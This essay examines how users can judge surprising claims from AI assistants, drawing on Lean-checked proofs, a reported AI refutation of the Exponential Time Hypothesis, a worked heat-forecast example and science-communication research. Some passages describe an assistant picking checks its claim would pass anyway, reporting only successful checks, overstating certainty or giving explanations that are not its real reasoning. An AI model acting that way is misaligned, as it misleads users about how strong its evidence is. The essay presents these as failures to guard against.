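The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems could be epistemic authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they say. "Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. Hauswald answered with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. The question is fair, since people rightly rely on thermometers,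 which have no concern for truth either.

Responsibility still matters indirectly. A weather service that puts its name to an AI forecast risks its reputation, so it has a reason to check the forecast, and its endorsement should make a false alarm less likely. Sparrow (2025) goes further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them, but this is too strict if the machine has a long and well-tested record.

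A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), proposes treating AIs as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. Scientists use analogies similarly, and this one would let people apply what philosophers have learned about choosing between human experts. Users would need to remember the analogy's limits, such as that twenty conversations with one assistant don't count as testimony from twenty witnesses.

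### What would justify trust

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research also set aside the question of whether an AI really has beliefs. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), they propose that trust should depend on three things people can verify: competence, falsifiability and intellectual virtues such as honesty about the limits of one's knowledge.

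Developers would have to demonstrate a system's competence in each subject before releasing it widely, with experts supervising the tests. They would also test whether it keeps up with events. A system that learns there is a new pope should revise its other beliefs about the Catholic Church that depend on who is pope. To cover reports of outcomes that users consider nearly impossible, the tests would need to include extreme conclusions as well as ordinary ones.

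Falsifiability means that the system should show what its conclusion is based on, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. The explanation has to be the system's real reasoning, but Marchal and colleagues warn that current models often reach an answer first and then produce a plausible explanation for it. A user may find no fault in such an explanation and still learn nothing about how the model got its answer.

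If AI comes to know more than people do in important areas, testers may no longer be able to mark its answers right or wrong. Marchal and colleagues suggest that testers should then judge whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability and consistency seem sound criteria, but plausibility is a poor test of a conclusion that conflicts with the tester's worldview, as when the king of Siam rejected the ambassador's true account of ice because he found it implausible.

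## Evidence the user can check without trusting the AI

The king of Siam could have found out about ice without deciding whether the ambassador was honest, by sending one of his own servants to Holland for the winter. An AI assistant can sometimes make this kind of check easier by giving the user evidence that would be just as good coming from a known liar, such as a correct proof.

In the odds rule, this kind of evidence works by lowering the false-report probability, because a false claim will seldom pass a good check. Every check still leaves something to trust, and the list below runs roughly from the least to the most:

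| Check | What the user does | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Runs a program that goes through every step | The program, and that the formal statement means what it seems to mean |
| Calculation | Runs it again | The data and the assumptions behind it |
| Public record | Looks it up | Whoever keeps the record |
| Independent expert | Asks for an opinion | The expert's knowledge, care and honesty |
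| Early prediction | Waits and looks | The estimate of how often the sign would appear anyway |

The order isn't strict, because a careful expert can be more reliable than a badly kept record. Users see the results of early predictions for themselves, but these predictions come last because a result means little without the estimate, which often comes from the AI. The checks also catch different mistakes. If the assistant has used another town's data, the resident will still get 46°C when they rerun the calculation, but the weather service's published readings would expose the error.

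### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two AI systems produced a result about 3-SAT that shocked specialists in the theory of computation. The problem in 3-SAT is to find out whether a group of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition specifies a position for each of three switches, and is met when at least one of the three is in its specified position.

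With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. For 30 switches, that takes about a billion steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page about an open problem, the best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, so each extra switch added about 31% to the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

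Nobody had proved ETH. Bill Gasarch writes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that one reason to believe such conjectures is that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. He says this is "not mathematical evidence" but is worth noting. The king of Siam had similar grounds for thinking that water never turned solid. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, said in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the strong version of ETH, but computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon.

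Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. Someone who gave up ETH would therefore have to reconsider many other beliefs about what computers can't do quickly.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Apart from minor factors, both algorithms take at most this many steps, for some constant C:

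2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n. So for any positive c, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which ETH ruled out.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with log log n squared, but still refutes ETH.

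Researchers soon found simpler arguments. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) linked to proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own.

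Fortnow hadn't verified the proof himself, but wrote that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had agreed to examine OpenAI's proof, were more guarded. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited other researchers to join the examination and warned that their own involvement didn't certify the claim. Novaknown quotes Impagliazzo as telling *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain". Holger Dell, a computer scientist in Copenhagen who wasn't involved, told *Science* that it was clearly a major breakthrough.

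Fortnow's confidence was reasonable even for someone who had firmly believed in ETH. Suppose a specialist gave ETH a 1% chance of being false, and thought that a true refutation would almost always pass both Lean and an outsider's reading of its formal statement, while a false one would pass both only once in 10,000 times. If a refutation passes both, the specialist's odds that ETH is false should rise from 1:99 to about 100:1, or 99%.

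Only a proof could show that the claim was true, because a sceptic who ran and timed the algorithm would have seen no improvement. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of a similar design would beat existing methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Szeider's figures are easier to check, because he published a short script that anyone can run.

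ETH's failure also did less damage to the field than it first seemed to. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results survive if researchers replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Where ETH implied that a problem needs 2^(cn) steps, the weaker hypothesis typically still rules out any method that takes 2^(n^a) steps, where a is any fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. And Fortnow pointed out that a conclusion drawn from ETH may be true even though ETH is false. Specialists could therefore accept the refutation and keep most of their other beliefs about which problems are hard.

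### What a proof checker leaves to be trusted

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the steps of a proof lead to the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the one people have in mind. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a few lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false.

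That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a file defined "prime" so that no number qualified, every claim about all primes would be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

A Lean file may also prove less than the paper claims. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard says that around 38 of these files don't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said they did. One of the papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. A reader who heard that all 290 papers were "checked in Lean" would wrongly believe that the main results of roughly one in eight had been checked.

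Someone therefore has to read the formal statement. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns users that people still need to check that the Lean statements match the original ones. For ETH, Szeider checked the statement the day after OpenAI's announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound.

A reader checking the proofs has to know what to look for. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes two versions of ETH. A different algorithm for each value of c is enough to refute the original, while refuting the "uniform" version takes a single algorithm that works for every c. The AI systems each found such an algorithm, so both versions are false. There was also a gap between the Lean proofs, which counted steps on a simplified theoretical machine, and the papers, which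 described an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent checker who worked with Claude agents, announced on 6 November that he had closed this gap.

Some statements are too long to read casually. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups from the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false.

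The kernel can also be wrong, and Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Running a proof through separately written kernels reduces this risk. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November 2026, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it this way the same day with the help of an AI coding tool. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof.

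Checking by hand is much slower. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says that mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof. Novaknown reports that it took 14 months for anyone to find a serious error in László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks.

### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physicists usually have to check a new calculation by redoing it. Suppose some physicists test an AI on their own unpublished research calculations, each of which took one of them about a day. They mark one of the AI's answers wrong because it differs from theirs, then recheck both calculations and find the mistake in their own.

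When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, the key may be more likely than the model to be wrong. If the key is wrong on 4% of questions and the model on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will be right in about two-thirds of disagreements. But rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the model's score, because it misses questions where the model and the key made the same mistake.

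A user with one surprising answer faces the same difficulty, but without an answer key. Paying an expert for a day to check one calculation makes sense only if a lot depends on it. Physicists have quicker partial checks, such as setting one force to zero and seeing whether the formula gives a result they already know. Many wrong formulas fail this test, though some can pass.

### A two-day test of the 46°C forecast

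The resident can't redo the physics of the atmosphere, but they can test the forecast before next week. Suppose the assistant predicts that the town's usual evening breeze won't arrive tonight or tomorrow. It says the chance of this is 80% if the town is going to reach 46°C and 5% if the forecast is wrong. The resident can check this by standing outside on both evenings.

In the ten million imaginary weeks, the assistant correctly forecasts 46°C 90 times and falsely forecasts it 1,000 times. The test divides those weeks like this:

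| | True forecasts | False forecasts | Chance of 46°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| No breeze on either evening | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| A breeze on at least one evening | 18 | 950 | 2% |

The 5% has to be the rate at which the breeze fails in weeks when the assistant has falsely forecast 46°C, and those weeks may differ from ordinary ones. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 false forecasts come from slips, such as a misread digit, and the breeze fails after 1% of them, the same rate as in ordinary weeks. The other 50 come from real masses of hot air that turn out a few degrees cooler than forecast, and the breeze fails in 80% of those weeks. That makes about 50 failures in 1,000. A resident who used the ordinary rate of 1% for all the false forecasts would put the chance of 46°C at 88% after two still evenings, when it should be 59%.

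Of the 122 weeks with two still evenings, 72 reach 46°C and another 40 fall only a few degrees short. After two still evenings, the resident can therefore be about 92% sure that extreme heat is coming but still quite unsure that it will reach 46°C. They can't use the breeze to tell 46°C from 43°C, so they would need a different sign, such as a temperature reading from inside the approaching air.

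The assistant has to name the sign and both probabilities before the first evening. Otherwise it could choose whatever happened as the sign and call the test a success. The resident could check the 5% against old forecasts and the weather service's wind records, if there are enough false forecasts. If there aren't, the resident has to take the assistant's word for how much the test means.

### Checks that users can't run, and checks the AI chooses

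Many claims can't be tested quickly. If an assistant says that a new material will crack after 40 years, a laboratory can speed up the ageing, but the result is informative only if fast ageing resembles slow ageing. Other predicted outcomes may give no early sign, and then the user can only weigh the AI's reasoning and its record on similar questions.

Even when a check exists, the user may be unable to run it. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people don't have such a machine and couldn't read the formal statement anyway.

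Users who can't check a proof themselves have to rely on people who can, as experts sometimes do. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. But he gave up on fully understanding some famous results in his own field, and accepts that people sometimes have to trust the authors and others "who hopefully have read the paper".

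A public check can help people who never run it if someone else has a reason to run it. Many specialists had results that depended on ETH, so someone would probably have found an obvious flaw in the refutation quickly. An assistant that publishes the code behind an obscure claim about one town's drains can't expect the same attention, so a lack of complaints would show very little.

An AI that chooses the checks can choose ones its claim would probably pass even if it were false. Clear skies tomorrow might be 95% likely if the forecast of 46°C is right and 85% likely if it is wrong. If the assistant had predicted clear skies as its check, a clear day would have raised the resident's belief in the forecast only from 8% to 9%. A user who hears only that the forecast "passed its first test" may think the evidence is much stronger.

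Running many checks and reporting only the successes is worse. Suppose the assistant checks 20 independent signs, each as reliable as the breeze, with a 5% chance of appearing after a false forecast. At least one will appear after 64% of false forecasts. If the assistant mentions only that one, a resident who knows about the other 19 should raise their belief from 8% to about 12%, while a resident who doesn't will raise it to 59%. The assistant may do this without meaning to deceive, for example by leaving out failed checks because they seem unimportant.

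The user can prevent some cherry-picking by choosing the check, or by asking a second source which result would be most surprising if the claim were false. When the AI has to choose, it should list every check before running any, then report all the results. A user who suspects that it secretly ran other checks can ask it to predict something that hasn't happened yet, since it can't already know which predictions will succeed.

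## How to word the report

The resident benefits from the checks only if they read far enough to learn about them. They may stop at the first line of the 46°C forecast if it looks like a mistake or a scare story. Physicists and astronomers have faced the same problem when their instruments gave results they hardly believed themselves.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Neutrinos are tiny particles that can pass through the Earth. From 2009 to 2011, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent beams of them through 730 km of rock to the OPERA detector, under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy. According to Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011), the OPERA team measured them arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

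As far as physicists know, nothing can travel faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) mentions neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987, whose speed matched that of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about 20 parts in a million, 10,000 times that limit, though they had far more energy.

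CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* contains the September 2011 announcement and later corrections. The announcement included the size of the effect, the number of neutrinos (over 15,000) and the precision of the measurements. It also included the caveats that the result was at odds with well-established laws of nature, and that earlier tests of Einstein's theory made a change to the theory an unlikely explanation. The team's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said months of checks had turned up no fault in the instruments. He declined to interpret the result, and the team asked other physicists to examine it and measure the neutrinos' speed independently.

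This was a good way to report an unbelievable result, but it left out how likely the team thought the result was to be true. After other experiments showed the result was wrong, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said this was "what we all expected deep down". If physicists already expected that in September, it was worth telling the public.

The margin of error alone could not show how likely the result was to be true. It was about 10 nanoseconds in total, and the effect was six times as large. Random error would produce such a gap only about once in a billion tries, but the margin covered only the errors that the team knew about. Suppose a physicist had given faster-than-light neutrinos a one in a million chance and thought that a careful team would report them by mistake one time in 1,000. After the announcement, the physicist should have put the chance at about 0.1%.

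In November, the team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, so they could match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. About 20 neutrinos arrived, again too early. This ruled out one possible error, but the fault was in the detector's timing system, which had not changed.

An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from a GPS receiver down to the detector's master clock. When the team measured the fibre's delay in December, it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Too little light was reaching the clock, so it ran late and made the neutrinos' journey seem shorter than it was. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly offset the error.

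Old records showed how long the cable had been loose. Some particles from cosmic rays pass through OPERA and then another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the cable. The evidence was already in the two experiments' archives when OPERA made its announcement.

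ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing, reported in March 2012 that seven neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. By June, all four experiments at Gran Sasso had results consistent with that speed. OPERA's corrected figure had neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would, well within its margin of error. Ereditato and the team's physics coordinator had resigned their posts in March after surviving a vote of no confidence, so their careful wording did not fully protect them.

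### A scale for claims about alien life

Astronomers who report signs of life on other planets have the opposite problem, since many people want to believe them. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, argue that scientists and journalists too often present such findings as either life or not life. The group, from NASA, proposed a Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale with seven levels. NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?* illustrates the first five with oxygen on a distant planet, and Scientific American describes all seven in plain words:

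| Level | What scientists have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected a possible sign of life | A telescope finds oxygen |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination | The signal isn't light reflected from Earth |
| 3 | Shown that life could plausibly produce the sign there | The planet seems to have an ocean |
| 4 | Ruled out known non-living sources | The air also contains methane, which would react with the oxygen and vanish unless something kept making both |
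| 5 | Found a second, independent sign | The planet's colours suggest forests or algae |
| 6 | Ruled out explanations that critics proposed later | New observations exclude an unusual chemical reaction |
| 7 | Found further biological activity in follow-up observations | A later telescope confirms a prediction about the planet's life |

Green and colleagues apply the scale to a Martian meteorite, ALH84001. In 1996, researchers concluded that several features of the rock, taken together, were evidence of ancient life. Other scientists then found ways the features could have formed without life, and most now think they did. The original finding could have counted as level 3, a useful step that called for more work. The researchers instead announced it as a discovery of life, so people remember it as a false claim.

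A claim's level shows which checks it has passed, not how likely it now is to be true, and a reader needs to know both. The meteorite claim arguably reached level 3, though the meteorite probably contains no signs of life, while another claim at the same level might be quite likely to be true. Green and colleagues leave open how to combine uncertain pieces of evidence into an overall confidence.

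The planet K2-18b, 124 light-years away, is a difficult case. In 2023, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported tentative signs there of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes almost entirely from living things such as marine algae. In April 2025, the team's paper *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* reported new evidence of DMS or a related gas. The evidence had a strength of about three sigma, meaning that noise alone would produce a signal that strong roughly three times in 1,000. The paper described this as "at the lower end of robustness" for scientific evidence.

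The strength of a three-sigma signal depends on which explanations the researchers compare, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the gas is 99.7% likely to be there. *Prospects for Detecting Signs of Life on Exoplanets in the JWST Era* (2025) points out that the 2023 figure came from comparing a model atmosphere of 11 chemicals, including DMS, with the same atmosphere without DMS. The comparison therefore didn't show whether some other gas would fit equally well. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) cites a later analysis in which several other gases, such as propyne, fitted the data better.

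Other astronomers quickly reanalysed the observations. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues, 2025) combined data from three of the telescope's instruments and found no statistically significant sign of either gas. Luque told the University of Chicago that the data were "much too noisy". Astronomy's *New study revisits signs of life on K2-18 b* reports that a NASA-led study in July also found no conclusive evidence of DMS, though it confirmed that the planet is rich in water.

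*K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) judges the claim by five questions that astrobiologists drew up to accompany proposals like the CoLD scale. The first is whether the signal is real, and most of the dispute has been about that, so the claim has not securely reached level 1 on the CoLD scale. The Cambridge team's suggestion of an ocean full of life, which Zimmer (2025) described in *The New York Times*, was several levels ahead of the evidence. A committee of the National Academies found the five questions clear and valuable, but thought scientists' opinions varied too much for everyone to adopt one scale.

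### Seven ways to respond to an anomaly

A clear statement of the evidence can still fail to change a reader's mind. In 1993, the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict their theories. The resident could respond to the forecast in any of them:

| Response | What the resident might do | What the assistant could add |
|---|---|---|
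| Ignore the data | Stop reading at "46°C" | A reason to keep reading, such as the danger |
| Reject the data | Decide that the assistant misread 36 | The checks for that mistake |
| Exclude the data from the theory's subject | Decide that the forecast is for the airport, not the town | The exact place |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Wait and see | A date by which new evidence will arrive |
| Reinterpret the data | Assume that it means an ordinary hot spell | A comparison with the record |
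| Change a minor part of the theory | Accept that the breeze will fail, but not that the town can get much hotter | What follows if the breeze fails |
| Change the theory | Accept that the town can reach 46°C | What to do about it |

Chinn and Brewer later added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The suggestions in the last column are only common sense, because a list of responses doesn't show what wording would prevent them.

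Nor should an assistant always try to get the resident to the bottom of the table. The physicists who held OPERA's result in abeyance were right. But waiting can be harmful when the outcome is dangerous. In June 2021, weather models predicted record heat in western North America about a week before it arrived. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, beating Canada's previous record of 45°C. The province's coroners attributed 619 deaths to the heat, nearly all of them indoors. Many of the victims lived alone and lacked air conditioning, so wording can't be blamed for all of these deaths. But a person can prepare for heat while still doubting that it will come.

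### Numbers and words for probability

People disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from its reports, readers tended to take the phrase to mean a considerably higher probability. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words.

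Words can also point a reader towards or away from an event. Collins and Hahn's *We might be wrong, but we think* describes a study by Karl Teigen in which one expert said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". After learning that oil had reached $20, participants thought the expert who said "possible" had meant a lower probability, but still judged that expert to have been more right.

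An assistant that gives 46°C an 8% chance could call it "possible" or "unlikely". Both are true, but a resident may prepare for the heat after reading "possible" and forget about it after reading "unlikely". Including the 8% figure doesn't remove this problem, but makes it easier to notice.

An AI can express uncertainty in numbers without losing much trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published experiments in which people read facts, such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning did. However, these were ordinary statistics that readers had little reason to think impossible.

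### Hedging does not protect a reputation

Speakers often soften a surprising claim by saying "I suspect" or "I might be wrong". This seems fair to the listener, and some linguists think it also protects the speaker's reputation if the claim turns out to be false. Collins and Hahn tested this idea in six experiments.

In the first four experiments, which together had 599 participants after exclusions, people rated reliable sources before and after the sources made an unlikely claim, such as a nurse recommending Valium for a cough. Ratings fell by almost the same amount whether or not the source hedged. In the experiments that checked, participants had noticed the hedges, since they rated hedged claims as much weaker than plain ones.

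The last two experiments, with about 200 people each, used new scenarios and a scale from 0 to 100. In the final one, participants also learned that the claim was wrong:

| What the source said | Average reliability, truth unknown | Average reliability, claim proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | 77 |
| The claim, without a hedge | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that..." | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think..." | 49 | 30 |

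The source lost over 20 points for making the claim, before anyone knew whether it was true. Saying "I might be wrong" may have helped a little after the claim turned out to be false, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so Collins and Hahn don't count this as clear evidence.

This suggests that an assistant can't rely on adding "I could be mistaken" to every answer to keep its user's trust. It can still hedge, because the hedges didn't clearly do any harm and hedging lets the user know how confident the assistant is. The experiments used human speakers and short verbal hedges, not an AI that gives a percentage, and the speakers gave no evidence for their strange claims. Collins and Hahn suggest that a source might lose less trust if it gave evidence or admitted that the claim was surprising, but they didn't test either.

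### Asking for an estimate first

The AI can also ask the user to guess a surprising figure before reporting it. Michael Ranney and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have asked participants to estimate a statistic, such as the rate of immigration, and to say what they would like it to be. The participants then learn the true figure and say whether their preference has changed. Surprising figures often change people's preferences, and writing down a guess first makes it harder to pretend to have known the answer all along.

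The method might help an assistant because the resident's guess would show what they already expect. But Ranney's participants were learning established statistics, while a forecast may be wrong. A question is also a poor way to begin an urgent warning, and someone who has just told an assistant that 46°C is impossible may feel they have to defend that answer.

### Whether to shade the truth

If people misread honest reports, an expert may be tempted to say something less accurate that leaves them with more accurate beliefs. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, transparent or honest. His main example is climate science.

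*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) describes John's view that non-experts learn from scientific institutions by assuming that an institution makes a claim only if it meets scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. This account doesn't require the speaker to be sincere, so a spokesperson who privately disagrees with a scientific consensus can still properly announce it.

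John objects to transparency because many people have a false picture of science. They think, for example, that good scientists are never stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. If they see how scientists work, they may lose trust in sound conclusions. They may also take an honest statement of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. John accepts that honesty should be the default, but thinks a falsely precise figure can sometimes lead people to a true belief when an honest one would not.

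John imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers would have ignored a single wolf, but the lie convinces them, correctly, that the sheep are in danger, and they save the flock. John does forbid "wishful speaking", in which scientists assert poorly established claims to achieve some goal other than spreading knowledge.

Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, replies that the shepherd disrespects the villagers just as a wishful speaker does, because both manipulate people's beliefs to get a result. Figdor also thinks John's account lacks a third assumption, that people give science priority over its competitors. Someone who can choose between a scientific body, a television channel and a friend's posts may trust whichever treats them with respect. Openness can help science win back that trust. Experts can also choose a clear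 and effective way to present a fact without lying about how sure they are.

Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, argues that experts have strong obligations to be open and honest because the public trusts them with an important role. These obligations hold even if a lie would preserve that trust.

*Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, so an institution that wanted only to be trusted would do best to lie about its failures. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that they don't expect perfection.

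John's argument is strongest for a single emergency with one audience. An AI assistant talks to millions of people, who discount its answers by different amounts. Suppose it is 60% sure of one forecast and 90% sure of another, but calls both certain because the resident is sceptical. A trusting neighbour who hears the same answers will be too confident in both. The resident can't tell which forecast is stronger, and will discount the assistant's next claim of certainty further after noticing that some have been wrong. A developer that rewarded an assistant for how much it changed users' beliefs would be training it to exaggerate.

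Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out the shepherd's approach. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and shouldn't tell even white lies or deliberately create false impressions through selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put bad news kindly, but it shouldn't be deliberately vague, and it should be willing to say things people don't want to hear.

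The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, similarly told them not to flatter users or mislead users by lying or withholding important information. Their rule of thumb was that a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

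That ranking fits questions with a known answer better than forecasts. If the assistant gives 46°C an 8% chance and the week turns out cool, its answer was neither right nor wrong, and saying nothing would have been worse. The rule of thumb works well here because an 8% chance of dangerous heat should affect what the resident does. Anthropic's request for calibration leads to the same conclusion.

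### Two reports of the 46°C forecast

Suppose the assistant has made the checks that justify 90% confidence. It could still report the forecast badly:

> Data from several sources suggest that your area could see record temperatures of up to 46°C next week. I might be wrong, because weather is hard to predict, but I suggest taking precautions.

The resident can't tell from this whether the chance is 1% or 90%. "Up to 46°C" would be true of a mild week, and "multiple data sources" gives them nothing to check. A better report would be:

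> I think there is about a 90% chance that your town will reach 46°C next Thursday. You have good reason to doubt this, because the record is 39°C and the evening breeze has always kept the town cooler. But a mass of very hot air is coming, and I expect it to block the breeze. I have checked that the data are for your town and that 46 isn't a misreading of 36. In tests across 600 towns, nine in ten of my forecasts of a new record that passed these checks came true. On Tuesday the weather service will publish balloon readings from the hot air. If that air is below 28°C at 1,500 metres, I am wrong about 46°C, though the week could still be very hot. I suggest finding somewhere with air conditioning for yourself and your elderly neighbour before Thursday. I wouldn't rely on a fan, which can make you hotter at that temperature.

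If the assistant hadn't made the checks, it should have begun by saying there was about an 8% chance of 46°C. The advice could stay much the same, since finding a cool room takes little effort.

Only some parts of the better report have experimental support, and the experiments involved claims that were less strange than this one:

| Part of the report | Support |
|---|---|
| A number beside "probably" | Experiments: numbers make words clearer, and numerical uncertainty costs little trust |
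| "About 90%" instead of certainty | Judgement, on grounds of honesty: Collins and Hahn found no clear evidence that verbal hedges protect a reputation |
| Granting the resident's doubt | Judgement: Collins and Hahn suggest something similar but didn't test it |
| The main reason | Judgement, for the same reason |
| The checks and the past record | Probability theory says that they should matter; their effect on readers is a judgement |
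| What would prove the forecast wrong | Judgement, based on scientific practice |
| What to do before Thursday | Judgement, based on the danger of extreme heat |

Putting "46°C" first is also a judgement call. It might lose some readers who would have continued if the assistant had begun with the hot air. But some people read only the first line, and they should at least learn that dangerous heat is likely.

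## How people respond when an AI contradicts them

Even if the assistant words the 46°C forecast well, it still has to convince a user who thinks the forecast is almost certainly wrong. Psychologists and economists have recently run several large experiments in which an AI contradicts people, and at first the results seem to conflict. In some, a four-word message makes people who were nearly certain less so, while in others a conversation full of evidence moves a belief by only ten or fifteen points out of a hundred.

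### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave one of two messages, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. One randomly chosen answer, from before or after the message, determined their chance of a $6 bonus under a proper scoring rule. The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of before-and-after answers.

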